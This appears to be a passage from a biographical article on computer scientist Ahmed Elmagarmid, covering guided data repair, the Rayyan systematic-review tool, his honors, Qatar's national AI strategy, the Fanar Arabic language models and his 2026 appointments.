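Here *w* is the weight of the rule, *p* is the estimated probability that the suggestion is right, *v* and *v*′ are the numbers of violations before and after the change, and *s* is the number of records that would satisfy the rule after it. In the paper's example, four of the eight customers have ZIP code 46360, so the rule for that code has a weight of 4/8. All four break the rule (the fourth has the wrong state), and correcting any one of them would leave three violations and one record that satisfies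 the rule. For three suggestions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the expected gain is 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 1.05, a number that is useful only for comparing groups.

At the start, *p* is just the similarity score. As the person confirms or rejects suggestions, a learning program replaces it with a better estimate. For each field, GDR trains ten decision trees on the answers so far, and each tree votes to accept a suggestion, reject it or keep the old value permanently. The person first reviews the suggestions on which the votes are most divided, since these are the most informative. The ALIAS system for matching records also puts the most informative cases first. With five trees, a split of three to one to one gives an uncertainty of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a split of four to one gives 0.45. Once the predictions look reliable, the person can leave the rest of the group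 to the program.

This works when errors follow a pattern. In the example, the records that H2 entered tend to have the right ZIP code but the wrong city, so a few answers about H2's records help predict the rest. Patterns have exceptions, however, and the person in the example accepts Michigan City for Tom and Jeff but rejects it for Rick, although Rick's address is identical to Jeff's. After each accepted change, GDR checks the rules again, since a correction can create new conflicts or make an older suggestion pointless.

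Yakout and colleagues tested GDR on two datasets. The first contained records of about 20,000 emergency room visits from 74 hospitals, which the researchers had corrected by hand using address lookup websites. The second was a public set of about 23,000 census records, to which they added random errors. They compared GDR with an automatic repair program and with versions of GDR that lacked one or more of its parts.

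On the hospital data, GDR matched the automatic program after the user had checked suggestions equal in number to about 10% of the faulty records, and it achieved about 90% of the possible improvement at 20%. On the census data, it reached about 94% at 30%, but the learning program made more mistakes there because random errors have little pattern to learn. A version without learning eventually repaired everything, since the user checked every change, but it needed far more answers from the user.

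These results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers simulated the user by looking up the correct answer each time, but real users make mistakes and get tired. They had also worked out the hospital rules while correcting the same records by hand, so the rules suited those errors unusually well. The main measure of improvement was how well the data fit the rules, and a wrong value can fit them too. Yakout and colleagues did check accuracy separately and found that it generally rose as the user answered more questions.

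GDR also depends on the rules being true. If a long street in Fort Wayne really had two ZIP codes, GDR would treat correct records as errors. The method also assumes that the user's answers never contradict a rule. Yakout and colleagues wanted to support more types of rules. NADEEF, a data cleaning system that Elmagarmid and others at QCRI presented in 2013, let users combine several types in one program.

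### Rayyan

Rayyan, Elmagarmid's best-known software from Doha, also learns from a person's decisions. It helps medical researchers screen studies for systematic reviews, which bring together all the studies on a question, such as whether a treatment works. A search for studies can return more than a thousand titles and abstracts, most of them irrelevant, and at least two people are supposed to check them. Mourad Ouzzani, Hossam Hammady and Elmagarmid, all from QCRI, described the free web and mobile app in *Rayyan* (2016), written with Zbys Fedorowicz, an experienced author of reviews for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in medicine.

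Rayyan drops common words such as "the" from each title and abstract, reduces the others to their stems, and extracts the resulting words and pairs of words. It adds the standard subject headings that medical databases use. As reviewers include or exclude studies, Rayyan uses their decisions to train a *support vector machine*, a classifier that finds the boundary separating the two groups by the widest margin. It then scores each unscreened study by how well it fits either group and shows the score as a rating of up to five stars. It repeats the process as reviewers make more decisions.

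The developers tested the classifier on 15 completed reviews of 310 to 3,465 studies each. They trained it on half of each review, tested it on the other half, and repeated this ten times. The average area under the curve was 0.87. This is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen relevant study above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

They also measured how much reading the ranking would save reviewers who accepted finding 95% of the relevant studies. On the half of the records that the classifier had not learned from, reviewers would read about 46%, compared with 95% in random order. This saving of 49 percentage points varied widely between reviews. If reviewers first had to screen the other half themselves, they would read about 73% of all the records. They would also miss some relevant studies, which is a serious problem in a review that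 is supposed to find everything, and in a new review they couldn't know when they had reached 95%.

The pilot, which began in December 2013, tested usability more than accuracy. Fedorowicz used Rayyan to repeat the screening for two Cochrane reviews he had already published, so he knew in advance which studies to include, as noted in the paper. The developers received early comments on the design from the smaller review, which had 273 records. In the larger one, with 1,030 records, he needed several rounds to find the 11 trials that the published review had included, and Rayyan's suggestions appeared only after he had included more than five studies.

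In a later survey, users estimated that Rayyan saved them an average of 40% of their time compared with other tools. This figure may be too high, because people who dislike a program are less likely to keep using it and answer a survey about it. By November 2016, Rayyan had more than 2,000 users in over 60 countries, who had uploaded more than 1.6 million citations.

Rayyan is now a commercial product with a limited free version. In the review *Rayyan.ai*, Kitchin (2026), a medical librarian, found that its predictions still came from a support vector machine, which now needs at least 50 decisions before it starts. Kitchin thought the screening interface was the best part and the newer AI features were weaker. In one trial, the tool for extracting data from papers filled in only about 20% of the requested fields and was not always consistent.

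At first Rayyan detected duplicate records automatically, but its developers later decided that users should control the process, as they explain in *Enhancing Transparency, Auditability, and Reproducibility of Deduplication in Systematic Reviews*. The program now suggests duplicates and, like guided data repair, leaves the decision to a person.

### Citations and honors

Elmagarmid's profile at Hamad Bin Khalifa University gives Google Scholar totals of 39,943 citations and an h-index of 76, meaning 76 of his publications have at least 76 citations each. It doesn't give separate figures for Rayyan and the 2007 survey of duplicate detection, so the totals don't show which has been more influential. Even separate figures would need careful comparison, because researchers often cite Rayyan just for having used it to screen studies, while they would normally cite the survey for its contents.

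His main honors are easier to establish, though sources differ by a year on some of the fellowships:

| Year | Honor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Presidential Young Investigator Award, National Science Foundation | Research early in an academic career |
| 1993 | Distinguished alumnus, Ohio State University | Career since his graduate degrees |
| 1995 | Distinguished alumnus, University of Dayton | Career since his bachelor's degree |
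| 2010 | Fellow, Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | Data integration and quality, and transaction management |
| 2012 | Fellow, Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Database management systems |
| 2014 | Fellow, American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | Leadership in computer science, and work on databases and data quality |
| 2019 | Contributions Award, ACM SIGMOD | Service to database researchers |

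The ACM date and reason come from ACM's own record, *Dr Ahmed Elmagarmid*. The IEEE fellowship took effect in January 2010, according to Purdue University's *Elmagarmid Named IEEE Fellow* (2010), although his Purdue profile dates it to 2009. Ohio State University's *CSE Alum in IEEE 2010 Fellow Class* gives the reason for the fellowship. The Peninsula's *QCRI official is Fellow of American Association for Advancing Science* (2015) reported that the AAAS fellowship belongs to the 2014 class, although the ceremony was in 2015.

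The SIGMOD award is from ACM's database research group, which runs a leading conference in the field. It recognizes research funding, education and professional service, while a separate prize, the Edgar F. Codd Innovations Award, is for technical contributions, according to SIGMOD Record's *SIGMOD Officers, Committees, and Awardees*. Elmagarmid received the SIGMOD award by unanimous decision for his service in North America and the Middle East, including founding and editing *Distributed and Parallel Databases*, according to Ohio State University's *SIGMOD Contribution Award* (2019). Hamad Bin Khalifa University's *Founding Director of Qatar Computing Research Institute Receives Prestigious Data Award* describes him as chair of ACM SIGMOD, but Ohio State University's wording, "PC for ACM SIGMOD", suggests the role was with the program committee of its conference.

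## National AI strategy, Fanar and his public views on AI, 2018 to 2026

By 2018 QCRI's researchers were using machine learning in much of their work, including guided data repair and Rayyan. That year Elmagarmid brought these projects together as the Qatar Center for Artificial Intelligence (QCAI), which used QCRI's building and some of its AI researchers. "Setting up a special arm to promote this is a natural progression," he said in HBKU's announcement. Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford and an adviser to QCRI, launched the center with a lecture on September 9, according to HBKU's *Oxford University’s Computing Chief to Attend Launch of QCRI’s Artificial Intelligence Center*.

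In *Impetus for QCAI*, Elmagarmid (2018) wrote that the new name would help QCRI explain its work to outsiders, approach officials and recruit staff. He also wanted the center to unite Qatar's separate AI efforts and develop a national strategy. He noted that decision trees and convolutional neural networks had existed for decades, and wrote that they seemed newly powerful partly because hardware had become faster and storage cheaper.

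### The national strategy

QCAI released a blueprint for the strategy in February 2019 (Chauhan, *QCAI releases National AI Strategy for Qatar*, 2019). The blueprint covers education, data, employment, business, research and ethics. The main proposals in QCRI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Qatar* (2019) include AI teaching at every level of school, fast residency permits for foreign specialists, and government guidelines on how well an algorithm must explain each type of decision. QCRI also wanted Qatar to lead talks on sharing data among small countries, since few of them have enough data to build AI products for export.

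The blueprint also recommends that Qatar build its own AI system rather than buy one if the system meets a specifically local need, if Qatar could lead the world in it, or if it is too strategic for outsiders to control. QCRI listed Arabic language processing first among its examples, five years before Fanar.

The government adopted the blueprint on October 29, 2019. *Qatar plots its AI future* (Araz, 2020) gives the date as October 30, but Gulf Times (2019) reported that the blueprint was launched on a Tuesday, which was the 29th. In HBKU's *Hamad Bin Khalifa University’s QCRI Plays Major Role in Developing and Promoting* (2019), Elmagarmid says Qatar could show other countries how to embrace an "AI+X Future", in which AI affects almost every important activity.

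It is unclear who wrote the strategy, because the document doesn't list its authors. Chauhan, who worked at QCAI, credits the center, while the minister of transport and communications said the government had developed the strategy with QCRI and experts from foreign universities. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, in *Dr. Sanjay Chawla*, lists the strategy among the projects to which Chawla, QCRI's chief scientist and the head of QCAI, contributed. Elmagarmid's biography for WISE, an education summit run by Qatar Foundation, says only that QCRI developed it "under his guidance". Elmagarmid clearly commissioned the work, since he had made a national strategy one of QCAI's aims, but there is no good evidence that he drafted the text.

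Elmagarmid had a seat on the national AI committee. The cabinet approved the committee on March 3, 2021, to help carry out the strategy, according to Verdict. The communications ministry would provide the head and two other members, and QCRI's representative would be vice-president, according to Gulf Times' *Committee to help implement Qatar Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The minister appointed the members in 2022 and made Hassan Jassim Al Sayed chairman, according to the ministry's page *The Artificial Intelligence Committee*.

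Another WISE biography calls Elmagarmid the committee's co-chair. This probably refers to the vice-president's seat, which the cabinet had reserved for QCRI, so "co-chair" may slightly overstate his rank. He and the chairman had probably worked together before, because a Hassan Al-Sayed was one of Elmagarmid's four co-authors on a 2021 article about the strategy.

### Fanar

Fanar, Arabic for "lighthouse", is a family of AI models that QCRI built with government sponsorship. The ministry announced the project in May 2024. In MCIT's *HE the Minister* (2024), Elmagarmid says QCRI wanted to use its long experience with Arabic for "the protection and growth of our mother tongue in the age of AI". The prime minister unveiled the first version at a summit in Doha that December, according to *His Excellency the Prime Minister unveils Fanar, a breakthrough in Arabic AI* (2024), from Qatar's Government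 Communications Office.

The main technical problem is a shortage of Arabic text. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 400 million people speak Arabic, but that it makes up only about 0.5% of web content, compared with about 46% for English. Arabic also builds many words from a small number of roots. The consonants *k-t-b*, for instance, give *kitab* (book), *katib* (writer) and *maktab* (office). Prefixes and suffixes add more forms, so each form appears less often in the training data. Regional dialects, which have no standard spelling and can be mutually unintelligible, divide the data further.

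The first release had two language models. QCRI trained Fanar Star from scratch, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It built the stronger model, Fanar Prime, which had 9 billion parameters, by further training Gemma 2, a Google model that anyone can download. The training data came to about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which about 40% were Arabic, 50% English and 10% computer code.

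Fanar 2.0, released in December 2025, replaced both with Fanar-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. QCRI started from Google's Gemma 3 and trained it on about 120 billion tokens, roughly an eighth as many as before but more carefully selected. It used three different mixtures of data, then combined the parameters of separately trained versions into one model, a technique called model merging.

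QCRI then trained the model to work as an assistant, first on example answers, then on longer texts, and finally on pairs of answers in which one was preferable. It used logs from Fanar's live service to guide the last stage. Fanar-27B can process 32,000 tokens at once, four times as many as the first release, and can reason step by step in Arabic or English before it answers.

Fanar-27B is one part of the platform. When someone asks how much zakat, the Islamic alms payment, they owe on their savings, a program called the orchestrator identifies the topic and sends the question to Fanar-Sadiq, the system for religious questions. Fanar-Sadiq passes it to a component that calculates zakat, and a smaller model, FanarGuard, then checks the answer. QCRI trained FanarGuard on 468,000 pairs of prompts and responses, labeled for harmlessness and cultural appropriateness. Other parts of the platform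 transcribe speech, create and interpret images, translate, and write classical poetry.

Abbas and colleagues compared Fanar-27B with Fanar Prime on eight tests. The last column, calculated from their scores, shows how much of the distance between the old score and 100 the new model closed:

| Test | Subject | Fanar Prime (9B) | Fanar-27B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU, Arabic | General knowledge | 58.3 | 67.4 | 22% |
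| ArabicMMLU | General knowledge | 67.4 | 74.7 | 22% |
| Nahw-MCQ | Arabic language | 40.0 | 46.9 | 12% |
| AraLingBench | Arabic language | 60.6 | 68.7 | 21% |
| Belebele | Arabic dialects | 83.3 | 86.8 | 21% |
| ACVA | Cultural awareness | 79.7 | 82.7 | 15% |
| MMLU | General knowledge, in English | 71.3 | 78.9 | 26% |
| PIQA | General knowledge, in English | 82.4 | 85.9 | 20% |

Abbas and colleagues treat these gains as evidence that better data can make up for having less data. They also credit the larger model, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Fanar-27B is three times the size of Fanar Prime and is built on a newer base model, Gemma 3. It closed more of the gap on the English MMLU than on any Arabic test, and it improved least on Nahw-MCQ and the test of cultural awareness, which are closer to Fanar's special purpose. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the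 improvement came from Gemma 3. Comparing Fanar-27B with the unmodified Gemma 3 would be a better test of what QCRI's own training added.

Elmagarmid is one of the paper's 36 authors, along with Mourad Ouzzani, who developed Rayyan with him. The list is alphabetical, so his place in it doesn't show what he contributed. In public he has mainly been the project's director and spokesman.

News reports are unreliable about the size of the second release. Qatar News Agency's *QRCI Executive Director to QNA* gives it 7 billion parameters and "over one trillion Arabic phonetic segments". The parameter count is Fanar Star's, and the segment count is probably a garbled reference to the trillion tokens used to train the first release, most of which were not Arabic.

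Elmagarmid said in *Fanar 2.0 a major leap in Arabic AI technology* (John, 2025) that work on Fanar 3.0 had begun and that QCRI would release it in December 2026. There was no sign of it yet as of December 5.

### How sovereign is it?

Elmagarmid's main argument for Fanar is that it is sovereign AI, meaning AI whose models, data and computing a country controls. He told Qatar News Agency that an organization can run Fanar in a closed system, so sensitive data never leaves it. According to the agency's paraphrase, he accepted that many global models "may be more powerful" but said they do not offer this protection.

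Privacy is a good reason to run a model locally, but a much weaker reason to train a national one. If hospital staff paste patient records into a chatbot run by a foreign company, the records go to that company's servers. Running Fanar on the hospital's own machines would avoid this, but so would running any other model the hospital can download, including the Gemma models on which QCRI built Fanar.

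It also applies only to closed installations. Anyone can use Fanar 2.0 through a public chat page or connect other software to it, as Mohamed Eltabakh, a principal scientist at QCRI, told John. People who do this send their text to QCRI instead of a foreign company. QCRI used logs from the live service to improve the model, so these users depend on its rules about what text it keeps and how it uses that text.

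Abbas and colleagues claim more broadly that QCRI designed, built and runs every component of Fanar 2.0 "with no dependency on external AI providers". This is a reasonable description of daily operation. QCRI already has Gemma 3's parameters and does not need Google's servers to run them, so Google could not cut off access as it could with a model it hosts. But the claim is wrong about where the central model came from. Google did most of the training, and QCRI did its part on 256 H100 chips from Nvidia, another American company.

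A rough calculation shows why QCRI did not start from scratch. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so 27 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens require about 2 × 10²² operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate in practice, 256 chips finish in a little over two days. Training on the roughly 14 trillion tokens that Google used for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would take the same chips more than eight months, not counting failed runs or experiments.

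By this measure Fanar has become less independent. The first release included a language model that QCRI had trained entirely itself, while the main model in the second is a modified Google model. If Google and other companies stopped publishing strong models, QCRI could keep using Fanar-27B but would struggle to build a competitive successor. Getting new chips would also depend on Nvidia and American export policy.

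*An AI-Enabled Future for Qatar and the Region* (Aboulnaga, Chawla and colleagues, 2021), the article Elmagarmid co-wrote about the national strategy, predicted that Qatar would remain "a net importer of AI technology for the foreseeable future" and succeed in a few niches, including Arabic. Fanar fits that description better than it fits the language of complete independence.

At the first launch, Elmagarmid himself argued that Fanar should serve a niche. "We are not trying to create a ChatGPT type in Fanar," he said (John, 2024, *Fanar aims to bolster global prominence of Arabic language in AI technologies*). He wanted a specialized model for Arabic speakers, whom he thought the internet had partly left out. He said Fanar's answers were "sensitive to our culture" because QCRI had trained it on Qatari, Arabic and Islamic material. He also said that most of its technology was QCRI's own,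 a claim that is more plausible for the speech and translation tools, which QCRI had worked on for years, than for a language model based on Gemma.

The cultural argument is a real reason to train a model rather than install an existing one. A general model may misquote scripture or misunderstand a dialect, and its developers may have little reason to fix this. Still, Arabic is an official language in more than 25 countries, whose people disagree about religion, politics and social customs. Elmagarmid told Qatar News Agency that Fanar's answers should respect local traditions, but the interview does not cover whose traditions should prevail when they conflict. That question matters more for a model with a government sponsor and a filter that scores answers for cultural fit.

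Other Gulf states have made different choices. In September 2026 the Saudi company HUMAIN announced an Arabic model that it had commissioned from MiniMax, a Chinese developer (TradeArabia, *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax*, 2026). A month later the United Arab Emirates presented Jais 3, developed by a university and a company in Abu Dhabi (Arafa, *Talking your language*, 2026). Fanar therefore has well-funded competition even in its niche.

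### Jobs, education and risk

Elmagarmid's views on the wider effects of AI come mostly from texts he wrote with others, so they may not be his alone. In the fullest of these, a 2021 article, Aboulnaga and colleagues cite a QCRI study which found that AI could assist with nearly 45% of the tasks in jobs held by Qataris, using products already on sale or patented technology. They thought office jobs were more exposed than manual ones, and most Qatari citizens work in offices, often for the government.

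They were nevertheless optimistic, arguing that many Qataris had more education than their jobs required, so retraining them to work with AI would be easier than in other countries. They suggested that universities with branches in Qatar, such as Carnegie Mellon, could provide the courses.

This argument covers only a small part of the workforce. According to the article, about 95% of workers in Qatar are foreigners, and AI would affect many of their occupations too. Most foreigners live in Qatar for a job, so losing it could also mean having to leave. The authors wanted to attract more foreign AI specialists but did not propose retraining the foreign workers already there. In the 2019 blueprint, QCRI also worried that cheap foreign labor would discourage companies from adopting AI, and recommended financial incentives to overcome this, but did not discuss what would happen to the workers.

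Aboulnaga and colleagues wanted children to learn early how to reason from data. A mathematics class might fit a curve to COVID-19 cases, for example, while a geography class compared how the virus spread in different countries. The blueprint also calls for students to learn to reject an AI system's recommendation when it clearly conflicts with common sense.

Most of the risks that Elmagarmid and his co-authors described in the 2021 article were harms that existing systems had already caused. They mentioned opaque decisions, racial bias in American software for criminal sentencing, and social media platforms that polarize societies by recommending whatever keeps people watching. They did not discuss AI systems that escape human control. They proposed keeping AI consistent with local ethics and reported that the government was forming a council to oversee the strategy. In 2023, Elmagarmid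 published *A Governance Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Qatar* with Chauhan, Chawla and Nazar.

### New posts in 2026

On April 21, 2026, the Amir of Qatar appointed Elmagarmid deputy chairman of a new board that oversees a state research foundation. The Peninsula's *Amir forms Board of Directors of Qatar Foundation for Supporting Innovation* (2026) calls the foundation the Qatar Foundation for Supporting Innovation and Scientific Research, while Qatar News Agency's *HH the Amir Issues Amiri Decision Establishing Board of Directors* (2026) calls it the Qatar Innovation and Scientific Research Foundation. Hessa Al Jaber chairs the board, whose other members include the chairman of Qai, Qatar's national AI company. Members serve renewable four-year terms.

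Later that year HBKU advertised for a new executive director of QCRI, the post Elmagarmid has held since 2010. The advertisement, *Executive Director*, gives a closing date of September 22, 2026, though the university would keep accepting applications until it filled the post. The new director must be ready to start in March 2027, and HBKU prefers candidates with an "uninterrupted, and active research track record" in computing. The advertisement does not mention Elmagarmid or explain the vacancy. He may be retiring or moving to other work, but no announcement of his departure had been found by early December 2026.
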